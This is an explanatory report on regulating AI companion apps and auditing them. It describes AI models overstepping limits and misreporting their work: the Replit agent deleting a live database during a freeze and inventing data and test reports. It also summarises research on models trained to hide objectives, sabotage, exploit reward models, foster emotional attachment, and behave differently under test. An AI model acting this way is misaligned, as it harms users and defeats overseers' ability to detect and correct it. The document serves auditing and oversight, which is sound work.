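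### Bans also depend on information

A ban on an ability does little unless someone can find out whether a companion has it. New York's attorney general must run a website for complaints, but Article 48 doesn't require operators to test their companions or report the results. Complaints may work well enough for behaviour that families can see, such as a chatbot telling a boy to keep secrets, which his father can screenshot. But families can't see whether the operator trained the model to keep children online at the expense of its guardrails, and a companion that complied in January may stop complying after an unannounced change in March.

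Under Colorado's proposed rules, as Tobey and colleagues describe them, the attorney general would decide whether an operator had taken "reasonable measures" based partly on how well it tested and monitored its companion, fixed problems and documented the work. An operator would have to produce records to defend itself, so in practice the restriction would lead to disclosure to an official instead of the user.

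A "capable of" test needs even more information, because someone has to look for behaviour that may not have occurred yet. It also discourages candour, as risk assessments do, because a company that finds a harmful ability can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. A duty to test would fix much of this.

These objections don't defeat the case for restrictions, but they do show that regulators would still need access to companies' records if a legislature restricted abilities. Notices to users are less important, since a 14-year-old shouldn't have to check whether her AI companion follows the rules.

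### Adults

The American bans on companion features apply to minors. Lawmakers can reasonably assume that a child doesn't fully understand what she's agreeing to, but a 40-year-old who wants a companion to say it loves him isn't obviously making a mistake. Article 48's list would remove most of what he is paying for. Restrictions are also harder to defend constitutionally than notices, because they limit what the product may say instead of adding a factual statement. *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups already call the New York law unconstitutionally vague and overbroad.

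The New York law will also affect adults. It defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, but it also requires operators to check a user's age before offering the restricted features. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which commented on an earlier version, objected that this effectively puts all users behind an age check. The operator can't just take an adult's word for their age and must offer more than one way to verify it, including one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

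For adults, a narrower restriction would be easier to justify than a ban on affection, which is the reason some of them use the product. Hardly anyone would choose a companion that makes them feel guilty for cancelling a subscription, so banning that technique would take away very little that users value.

### What younger users would lose

Read literally, Article 48 prohibits many harmless things. A chatbot couldn't play Abraham Lincoln for a 16-year-old revising for a history exam, because it would be suggesting that it was a human character. If she asked which of two opening paragraphs it preferred, its answer might count as a personal opinion. If she mentioned on Monday that she was diabetic, it couldn't use that on Tuesday to suggest a suitable lunch.

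The attorney general is unlikely to sue over any of these examples, but a company's lawyers have to work from the text. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, which raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Some operators may decide it is safer to withdraw a product from minors altogether, as China's largest AI companies did with user-built personas. The Business Council argues that this would hurt poorer students most, because they may use AI in place of a private tutor.

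Supporters think the harms to children justify such losses, because having to repeat a dietary requirement is trivial compared with a death. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, pointed to Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT.

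But memory can also protect children. If a boy tells his companion on Monday that he wants to die, a safer companion would remember this when he sounds low on Wednesday. Connecticut's law seems to depend on this kind of memory, because it requires a more careful response when a user expresses suicidal thoughts again after a first referral. New York's limit on using earlier information about mental health has no exception for safety. An operator could perhaps store a warning flag in a separate system and argue that the companion itself isn't using the information, but a cautious operator might delete the information.

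Removing an ability is also a change, and Replika's users showed how much an unannounced change can hurt. In January 2027, a New York teenager who has confided in the same companion for a year may find that it no longer remembers her problems and denies being her friend, and Article 48 doesn't require anyone to warn her.

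## Finding abilities a company has not disclosed or does not know about

Laws that require disclosure and laws that ban abilities both depend on someone being able to find out what a companion can do. Sometimes this is easy. If an operator has connected its companion to a web search service, the connection is in the operator's software. If it has told the model to time subscription offers to a user's mood, the instruction is probably in the system prompt. An auditor who can see the software and the prompt might find these abilities in an afternoon. Abilities that a model picked up in training are much harder to find, because nobody wrote them down. The developer has the billions of numbers that produce the model's replies, but it can't simply read a list of abilities off them.

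### How testers look for abilities

The cheapest method is to hold test conversations, in which a tester sends the model a set of messages and grades the replies by hand or with another model. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool that automates this, using an AI agent to hold whole conversations based on short written instructions. Anthropic tried it on 14 models with 111 instructions. For a companion, an instruction might be to play a 15-year-old who has fallen out with her friends and see whether the companion encourages her to make up with them. Testers using this method mostly find the behavior they thought to look for.

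Expert red-teaming is more flexible because the tester can follow up on anything odd. A child psychologist might notice that a companion becomes clingy when she mentions a holiday, then check whether it does the same when she mentions a school trip or a new boyfriend. In March 2026, Anthropic described a way to automate part of this work by searching for categories of user message that reliably bring out failures in a model's character. A category is more useful to an operator than a single bad reply because the operator can test a fix on many different messages.

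Some abilities don't show up in conversation until someone gives the model a little extra training. To test the invented base model that can work out a user's home town from bus routes and turns of phrase, an auditor could fine-tune a copy on a few hundred messages labelled with the right town. If the copy then identifies strangers' home towns accurately, the model probably had most of the ability already. The extra training may have taught it something new, but an operator could give it the same training just as easily.

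The last method is to inspect the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can break these down into patterns they can label, such as one that appears when the text is about regulation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer technique, in which one copy of the model describes an activation in ordinary words and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores. The descriptions can still be wrong (one mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text), so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

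Whichever method a tester uses, some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

### Abilities that come from the whole product

Suppose a base model is fairly good at judging from a message whether the writer is sad. The developer notes this in its tests, and nobody worries about it. An operator then adds persistent memory, a tool for sending notifications, and a line in the system prompt about keeping users engaged. From the stored conversations, the companion can tell that one lonely user is usually at her lowest on Sunday evenings, and it can now contact her when she is least likely to ignore it. The developer's tests couldn't have found this ability, because it didn't exist until the operator put the parts together.

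In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "abstraction error" to mean testing one component and drawing conclusions about the whole system. They write about the leading AI developers, but they want auditors to cover risks including addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, which matter at least as much for companion AIs.

Testing the finished companion takes more work than testing the model inside it. A new test account has an empty memory, so the auditor has to either chat for months or get the operator to load an invented history. The auditor should also run the tests with the safety filters on, to see what users normally experience, and again with them off, to see how badly the companion could behave if the filters failed.

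### The model with a hidden objective

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model's makers had deliberately hidden. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned about these flaws from invented documents. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave recipes higher scores if they included chocolate, so the model put chocolate in every recipe. The researchers trained it to conceal the reason for this and dozens of similar habits. To succeed, auditors had to discover the single objective behind them.

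*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four human teams succeeded. That is encouraging, but four teams are a small sample. People in an experiment like this also have good reason to suspect that there is something to find, whereas an auditor at a real company doesn't know whether there is.

In Anthropic's earlier runs of this test, the internal inspection tools that led to a win worked by helping the auditor trace the model's strange habits to the training data that had caused them. Prompting the model in unusual ways was less productive. Two such techniques revealed something about the flaws in only 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples, according to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. When these researchers built a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, neither technique worked. They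 found an internal pattern that appeared whenever the model showed one of its habits, but they didn't test whether an auditor would understand it.

Human auditors are scarce and can't repeat a test once they know the answer, so in July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported how AI agents did on the same test. A single agent with chat, a search tool for the training data and internal inspection tools found the objective 13 per cent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, but pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42 per cent. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had also used this test while developing them. A different agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations with each model, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review its many transcripts.

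In May 2026, Anthropic repeated the test without giving the auditor the training data used to plant the objective. The auditor succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time with the older inspection tools, and between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with the new tool, which describes activations in words.

### AuditBench and the test with saboteurs

Finding out which kinds of hidden behaviour are easy or hard to detect requires testing more than one. AuditBench has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues made four models, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to reveal it. In one of the 14, which would be very worrying in a companion, the model steers conversations towards emotional connection so that the user becomes attached.

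An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. When it could only chat with the model and write its system prompt, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. With the best additional tool, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent. In this tool, a helper model wrote many varied pieces of text, and the target model continued them outside the usual chat format.

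The agent's success varied widely between behaviours. It reliably found emotional bonding, flattery and self-promotion just by chatting, because the models show them in ordinary replies. It rarely caught the model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. A companion that behaved badly only towards the recently bereaved would be hard to catch for the same reason. The agent did much better when a helper model had the target write messages as if it were the user. Some of these imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

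Gradual changes were also difficult to identify. One model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Some agents mistook this for sycophancy even though they had summaries of test conversations that described it directly. This is a bad sign for auditing companions, whose conversations can continue for years.

Internal inspection helped a little with the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly worsened results on those trained more strongly against revealing their behaviour. One technique meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent when it used this technique. A regulator who believed such an admission could accuse a company of something it hadn't done.

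Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless models, which makes the test more like a real audit. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 instructions, but by itself it flagged only one saboteur. A human researcher who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

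The automated auditor had usually detected the sabotage in individual conversations, but that evidence was lost when the auditor averaged the scores and wrote its overall report. An oversight body that receives only a summary, as California's attorney general will under Adam's Law, could miss a problem in the same way.

| Test | What the automated auditor could use | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, July 2025 | Chat, training data and internal inspection | 13% for one agent, 42% for many agents pooled |
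| Hidden objective, May 2026 | Older inspection tools, without the planted training data | Under 3% |
| Hidden objective, May 2026 | Descriptions of activations, without the planted training data | 12–15% |
| AuditBench, all models | Chat and system prompts | 35.5% |
| AuditBench, all models | The same, plus the best extra tool | 58.0% |
| AuditBench, hardest group of models | Average across all sets of tools | 22.2% |
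| Saboteurs, January 2026 | Automated test conversations | 1 of 3, or 3 of 3 with a human reviewer |

The percentages for different tests aren't directly comparable, since finding one secret objective is a different task from naming a behaviour in ten guesses. They may also date quickly, because the AuditBench agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model would probably do better. But the researchers planted all these behaviours through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than behaviours a model acquires by accident.

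### How much access an outside auditor needs

An auditor with black-box access can send a system messages and see its replies, but can't look inside it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat, and show how the system would really behave. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that serious audits need more. Both papers can be right, and the experiments suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on what they are trying to find.

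With just an ordinary account and without the operator's permission, a journalist or a regulator's junior employee could catch a companion that pushes every user towards emotional attachment. But AuditBench's chat-only agent had one advantage over them, because it could write the system prompt, which a companion's user normally can't.

To find behaviour that appears only with certain users, an auditor needs to run thousands of conversations, vary the user's age and history, and preferably prompt the model outside the app. The best AuditBench tools all worked this way. They count as black-box tools because they don't inspect the model's internals, but an auditor could use them only with a direct connection to the model, not through a companion's chat window. The operator or developer has to provide that connection.

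Seeing the training data helps an auditor most in learning why a model behaves as it does, which matters when the question is whether a company meant to make its companion manipulative. To understand what the rest of the product contributes, the auditor needs the system prompt, the list of tools and the rules for what goes into memory. These would be the easiest things for an operator to hand over, and for a companion, an auditor may well learn more from them than from the model's activations.

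Operators can't always grant the access an auditor wants. An auditor would probably have to ask the developer to inspect the internals or training data of a commercial model, like most of Nomi's. Developers can agree to this kind of testing, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they evaluated each other's leading public models. If an auditor can download a community model like Chub AI's, she can inspect and fine-tune her own copy without asking anyone, although whoever trained it may have left no record of the training data.

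Cost is another limit. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that an audit lasting from a few weeks to a few months, mostly with black-box access, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. One with deeper access and staff interviews might cost $1 million or more. These estimates are for audits of the most advanced AI systems and dangers such as cyberattacks, so auditing a companion should cost less. A small operator could instead run a free tool such as Petri and have someone read the worst transcripts.

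The cheaper audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimate would leave large gaps. They say it can find obvious conflicts between a company's policies and its documents, and dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests. It can't find abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out, or anything the company conceals on purpose, because the auditor mostly has to take the company's word. Auditors need months of direct evidence to catch sloppiness and selective reporting.

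### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose an operator runs 3,000 test chats to see whether its companion ever discourages users from seeing their friends, and it finds no case. The true rate could still be above zero. If the companion does this in a share *p* of chats, the chance that *n* independent chats all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

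(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. For 3,000 clean chats, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. A service with 10 million chats a day could have up to 10,000 cases a day and still be consistent with the test. To bring the limit down to 10 cases a day, the operator would need 3 million clean chats.

The formula also works only if the grader never misses a case. If the grader catches only half, the limit doubles to 0.2 per cent, or 20,000 cases a day.

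A more serious problem is that the test chats have to resemble real ones. Suppose 1 per cent of chats involve a user in crisis, and the companion misbehaves only in those. A representative sample of 3,000 would include about 30 such chats. If all 30 were clean, the upper limit for this group would be roughly 10 per cent, so all 10,000 possible daily cases could involve the users least able to cope with them. It would be much better for the operator to run all 3,000 chats with simulated users in crisis. If none showed the behaviour, the limit for this group would be 0.1 per cent, or about 100 of the group's 100,000 daily chats.

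Automated audits usually look for trouble instead of sampling ordinary use, so their results don't translate into a rate for real users. If all 2,100 conversations in the saboteur test had been clean, the formula would give a limit of about 0.14 per cent. But that limit would apply only to the auditor's deliberately provocative instructions, and several conversations probably came from each instruction, so they weren't fully independent. A clean result from a hard test is still reassuring, because it shows that a determined search for trouble found none.

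Real use is a much larger test than any company can run. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that evaluations before release don't always predict what happens afterwards, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests. If a companion told 10,000 people a day to avoid their friends, some of those people would post screenshots. An operator that reads its complaints could learn about behaviour too rare for its tests to find, but only if users can recognise it, and they probably couldn't recognise that an offer had arrived when they were loneliest.

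### What a company can honestly certify

Tests cannot prove that a companion lacks an ability, however many of them find nothing, though a single example can prove that it has one. An operator therefore cannot honestly certify that its companion has no hidden abilities or that it is incapable of manipulating anyone. If a law required such a certificate, careful companies would have to refuse to sign it, even though careless ones would.

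A company can certify what it tested, how it tested it and what it found. The model conclusions that Brundage and colleagues offer auditors are worded this way. One begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence", and then names a specific ability. An operator's version might read:

> In October 2027, we ran 3,000 conversations with simulated users aged 13 to 17, using the current model and system prompt, with notifications switched on and six months of invented memories. An AI grader and two staff members looked for replies that discouraged the user from seeing friends. They found none. We did not test voice calls or languages other than English.

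A regulator can check every sentence of this statement against the operator's records, and a rival expert can see where it is weak. The last sentence may be the most useful, because it shows where to look next. The statement would also take fairly little effort to produce, since it describes work the operator has already done.

A duty to disclose abilities is therefore workable if it covers abilities the operator built or knows about and the results of tests for a list of dangerous abilities. Someone has to keep that list up to date, and operators shouldn't do this alone, because a company could easily pass by testing only for abilities its companion lacks.

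Any such statement also needs an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include their assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They say this can happen within days or weeks. If the operator replaced its base model in November, the October tests would apply to a version of the companion that was no longer in use.

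## Checking which model a companion runs on and whether it has changed

Outsiders need a way to check which model a companion runs on so they can tell when old test results no longer apply. The easiest way is to find the model's name somewhere the company has accidentally left it visible.

A developer known as Fynn did this in March 2026 to Cursor, which makes AI programming tools. Cursor had released a coding model called Composer 2 without naming the model it had started from. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that made it readable and, within hours, found an identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so anyone can download it. "Rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a form of further training. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception with its previous model, and it quickly did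 so again.

Cursor confirmed the finding the same day. According to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, one of its vice presidents said about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into Kimi and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial arrangement, so Cursor had the right to use the model but hadn't told its customers. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out that Cursor competes with OpenAI and Anthropic while depending on their models, which gives it a strong reason to want its own.

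Cursor later described Composer 2's training in a paper, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. In May, The Indian Express reported in *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) that Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, started from the same version of Kimi. By November, Cursor had told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Faisal's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (2026). People can therefore care about a model's origin for reasons unrelated to its performance.

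Fynn's method would probably work less often on companion apps and talking toys. If the maker's own server relays every message to the model, a parent who intercepts the toy's traffic will see the model's name only if that server passes it on. eSafety ordered companion companies to name their models, but ordinary users can't do that.

### Asking the model

A user could ask the companion what it runs on, but models often get this wrong. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models claimed to come from the wrong developer. Five of them named OpenAI, and some named different developers depending on how the researchers asked. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity, the wrong answers were mostly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Models probably pick up these names from training text written by or about other chatbots. Because OpenAI is such a common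 wrong answer, a companion's claim to come from OpenAI is weak evidence that it does.

Even a correct answer may come from the system prompt rather than the model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that a version of GPT-4o became confused when asked through the API which version of Claude it was. The public web versions of the models in its main studies appeared to have system instructions stating their identity. A companion's operator could put any name in its system prompt.

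Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, told three models from other developers that they were LLaMA, made by Meta. The models then identified themselves correctly much less often, though one occasionally still named Mistral AI as its developer. An answer that contradicts what the model was told is better evidence than one that repeats it, but an auditor would still want to confirm it another way. Models were even less accurate about technical details such as their size, which they got right less than 5 per cent of the time.

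A companion may also misreport its abilities. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes models that claim abilities belonging to other models, so a companion's own list may include abilities it lacks and omit ones it has.

### Fingerprints and weights

Different models answer the same question in recognisably different ways. A method called LLMmap sends a model a fixed set of questions, measures how close its answers are to those of known models, and takes the closest known model as the best guess.

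Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used LLMmap to test three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of the 24 endpoints they tested (addresses where software can reach a particular model), 11 failed. The "GPT-5" sold by two resellers answered most like GLM-4, a much smaller open-weight model, and the "GPT-4o-mini" sold by another resembled Qwen2.5-7B.

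To measure the method's errors, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own and secretly swapped the model behind three of them. LLMmap wrongly flagged an unswapped endpoint in 3 per cent of trials and missed a swap in 5 per cent. At a 3 per cent error rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 unswapped endpoints on average, so chance can't easily explain 11 failures. Zhang and colleagues still say a match supports a model's identity but doesn't prove it.

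Fingerprinting would be harder with a companion, because its persona and further training affect many of its answers. The auditor's library also has to include the right model, or even the closest match will be wrong. LLMmap was designed to ignore small differences between versions, which helps it recognise a base model after some fine-tuning but makes it poor at detecting minor updates.

If the auditor can get the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), she can compare them with those of a suspected parent. Models trained separately from scratch have unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned copy usually stays close to the original. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that LoRA, a popular low-compute method of fine-tuning, moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 250 times less than ordinary fine-tuning over the same 256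 steps. LoRA is the hardest kind of fine-tuning to detect from a model's answers, but its small effect on the weights should make a copy's parent easy to recognise. Heavy retraining, like Cursor's, would make the comparison less clear.

### Model Equality Testing

Often the question is narrower, such as whether a service really runs the model it names. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, answered this with a statistical comparison of two piles of replies to the same prompts. One pile comes from a trusted copy of the model and the other from the service. For any two replies to a prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word), and call this their similarity. The test then calculates:

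*D* = average similarity within pile 1 + average similarity within pile 2 − 2 × average similarity between the piles

If the same model wrote both piles, replies from different piles should resemble each other as much as replies from the same pile, so *D* should be close to zero. To judge whether *D* is unusually large, the auditor can shuffle all the replies into two new piles many times, recalculating *D* each time. If the original *D* is higher than 95 per cent of the shuffled values, the difference is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

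In simulations with ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for changes such as quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave replies that differed significantly from those produced by the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

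Quantisation or different settings could explain many of the 11 failures, so they don't show that all 11 endpoints secretly ran some other model. A few endpoints, though, differed from the published model as much as an entirely different model would. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the replies. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

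Other researchers have had less success with the test. Cai and colleagues found that it detected quantisation in smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, and in Zhang and colleagues' controlled trials it missed 18.67 per cent of swaps. The test also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and only the developer has one for a closed commercial model. An auditor can instead compare the service's current replies with last month's, but then the test can only show whether the service has changed since.

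### Cheaper ways to notice a change

Two newer methods make it affordable to check for changes every hour. The first uses log probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. Some APIs return them with the reply. Chauvin and colleagues sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and checked whether the average log probabilities had shifted.

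*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes the second method, B3IT, which needs only the model's text output. It depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always outputs the most probable next token. For a few prompts, though, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model may output either one. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, after which only one of the tokens appears.

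B3IT finds up to five such prompts and samples each one 50 times as a reference. Each later check takes only three samples per prompt. Three samples from an even tie will all match by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts in only about one in a thousand checks.

The table gives the cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. Accuracy is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two papers used different sets of altered models, so small differences between their accuracy figures mean little.

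| Method | What the tester needs | Cost per year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking (2025) | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Model Equality Testing, in the 2025 comparison | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| B3IT (2026) | Text and control of temperature | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Model Equality Testing at the lowest temperature, in the 2026 comparison | Text and control of temperature | $67 | 0.88 |

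Both methods have found apparent changes in commercial services. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 changes across 189 endpoints over about four months, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two, Lambda and Nebius AI, wouldn't share details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. B3IT found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

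Neither method works everywhere. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many companies' models, supplied log probabilities, and B3IT found suitable prompts at 78 per cent of the endpoints it tried. Both methods can also react to hardware or software changes that users would never notice.

Users can't run either test properly from a chat window because they can't set the temperature or remove the system prompt and their own earlier messages. But a companion's operator can run both on the API it buys from a developer. For a couple of dollars a year, even a company as small as Nomi could find out within hours that its supplier had changed the model, and repeat its safety tests.

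Sometimes even the developer doesn't know something has changed. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs that degraded Anthropic's Claude models for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Testing a companion's farewells

Most users would care less about a shift in log probabilities than about whether their companion has become clingier. An auditor can test for that through the ordinary app. Suppose she has test users say goodnight to a companion 400 times before an update and 400 times after it. The companion urges them to stay in 30 per cent of the farewells before the update and 40 per cent afterwards. Across both groups, the share is 35 per cent, so the standard test gives:

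*z* = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 2.97

The *p*-value is about 0.003, meaning that if nothing had really changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about three times in a thousand. With only 100 farewells in each group, the same percentages give *z* ≈ 1.48 and *p* ≈ 0.14, so the auditor couldn't tell a real change from chance.

That wouldn't show that the companion had stayed the same. If the true rates were 30 and 40 per cent, a test with 100 farewells in each group would miss the change about two times in three, and a test with 400 in each group would miss it about one time in six.

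Frequent testing causes the opposite problem. An auditor who runs a new test every week at the 5 per cent level should expect 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year, and has about a 93 per cent chance of at least one if the tests are independent. She could use a stricter threshold of about 0.001, but then even the result with 400 farewells wouldn't meet it. Repeating the test with new conversations after each alarm would usually be better. The test and its repeat would then both give a false alarm only about once every eight years.

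The auditor also has to keep everything else the same. If an AI model grades the farewells, that model may have changed too, so she should have it regrade the old conversations along with the new ones. She should also choose the comparison date before looking at the results, because someone who tries 20 dates will probably find one that looks suspicious.

Even a clear result doesn't identify what the operator changed. If B3IT detects no change in the underlying model, the auditor should next check the system prompt, memory and filters.

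### Changes these tests miss

Operators often try a change on a small share of users first. Suppose an operator makes its companion clingier for 2 per cent of accounts, raising the rate of clingy replies to farewells on those accounts from 30 to 40 per cent. The rate across all accounts rises only to 30.2 per cent. An auditor would need about 400,000 farewells in each of the two groups it compared to have a 50 per cent chance of detecting the change.

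Changes to memory are also easy to miss, because memory normally sits outside the model. An operator could delete or rewrite much of what a companion remembers about someone without changing the result of a test that sends a single letter to the API. Tests with new, empty accounts would miss the change too.

These tests can also miss changes that appear only in rare situations. When OpenAI moved sensitive chats to other models in 2025, a monitor that only sent "x" would probably not have triggered the switch. The farewell test would miss a companion that became clingy only with users who had mentioned a divorce, unless some of the test users had mentioned one.

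A dishonest company could also cheat by recognising common test questions and sending only those to the genuine model, as Cai and colleagues describe. Or it could use a cheaper model for a random share of requests, which makes the statistical difference smaller. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that detects such mixtures better, but it is designed for open-weight models.

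### Signed version records

A company already knows most of what these tests try to infer, so it would be simpler to require it to keep a record of every version. For a companion, a useful record would contain:

- the base model's name, version and developer
- any later training
- the system prompt, tools, filters and rules for memory
- the date of release and the share of users who received it

A record of the model a companion runs on is similar to the lists of components that software companies keep for their programs. For large files such as model weights, the record can include a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The operator then adds a digital signature, which shows who made the record and no longer matches if someone edits it. If the operator must also send each record to a regulator on the day of release, it can't secretly replace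 the record later.

Such records would cover the experiment on 2 per cent of users, the new memory rules and the special treatment of divorced users, but only if the operator wrote them down honestly.

But a signed record can still be false or incomplete. If Cursor had signed a record that gave only the model's name, "Composer 2", it would have been authentic but almost useless. An operator that rents a model through an API can record only the name the supplier provides, so the model's developer would also need to keep signed records.

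Special hardware could provide stronger evidence. Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can help prove which model produced a reply. They work only if the company running the model has the right hardware and agrees to use it. Mathematical proofs could also show which model produced a reply, without special hardware, but one system takes several minutes to generate a proof for a medium-sized model, which is far too slow for a chat.

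Until such proofs are practical, regulators could use cheap outside tests to check the signed records. This could work as it did with Together AI, where researchers detected a change and found an entry in the company's public changelog that explained it. If a test showed a lasting change on a date with no entry, the regulator would have good reason to ask the company what it did that day.

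## Detecting undisclosed changes to a person's records or behaviour

A version record can show that an operator gave its companion access to users' calendars on 1 March, but not that the companion deleted one woman's dinner with a friend four days later, or that she has seen less of her friends since. The deletion is much easier to investigate than the change in her behaviour, because software could have saved the earlier state of her calendar and she knows whether she meant to go. There is no such record of her social life, and she may believe that staying in was her own idea.

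### Memory, transcripts and outside records

A companion's memory of its user usually consists of short notes that software writes from their conversations, such as "has a sister, Anna" or "sleeps badly". The software may merge and rewrite these notes as they accumulate, which can introduce errors nobody intended. If it records an argument with Anna about parking as a falling-out, the companion could treat Anna as an enemy for months.

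The transcript is the best check on the notes because it holds the messages themselves. Each note should trace back to something the user said. An operator that secretly edited a transcript would do more damage than one that edited a note, because it would remove the evidence needed to check the other records.

A companion with the right tools can also edit outside records, such as a calendar, a contact list or a health diary. Mistakes in these records can affect other people. For example, a wrong calendar entry could leave a friend waiting at a restaurant. But another company often holds these records, and it may keep a history of changes that the companion's operator can't alter.

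### The Replit agent

One well-known case of an AI system damaging someone's records involves a coding tool rather than a companion. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes code and carries out tasks by itself. Although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

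Replit's agent had apparently been inventing records before it deleted the database. Lemkin complained that the agent was hiding bugs "by creating fake data, fake reports" and giving him false information about a software test, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He separately described a database of 4,000 records that the agent had filled with fictional people. After the deletion, the agent told him that he couldn't restore the lost data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit attributed the agent's false claim to "hallucination", according to SFist (2025).

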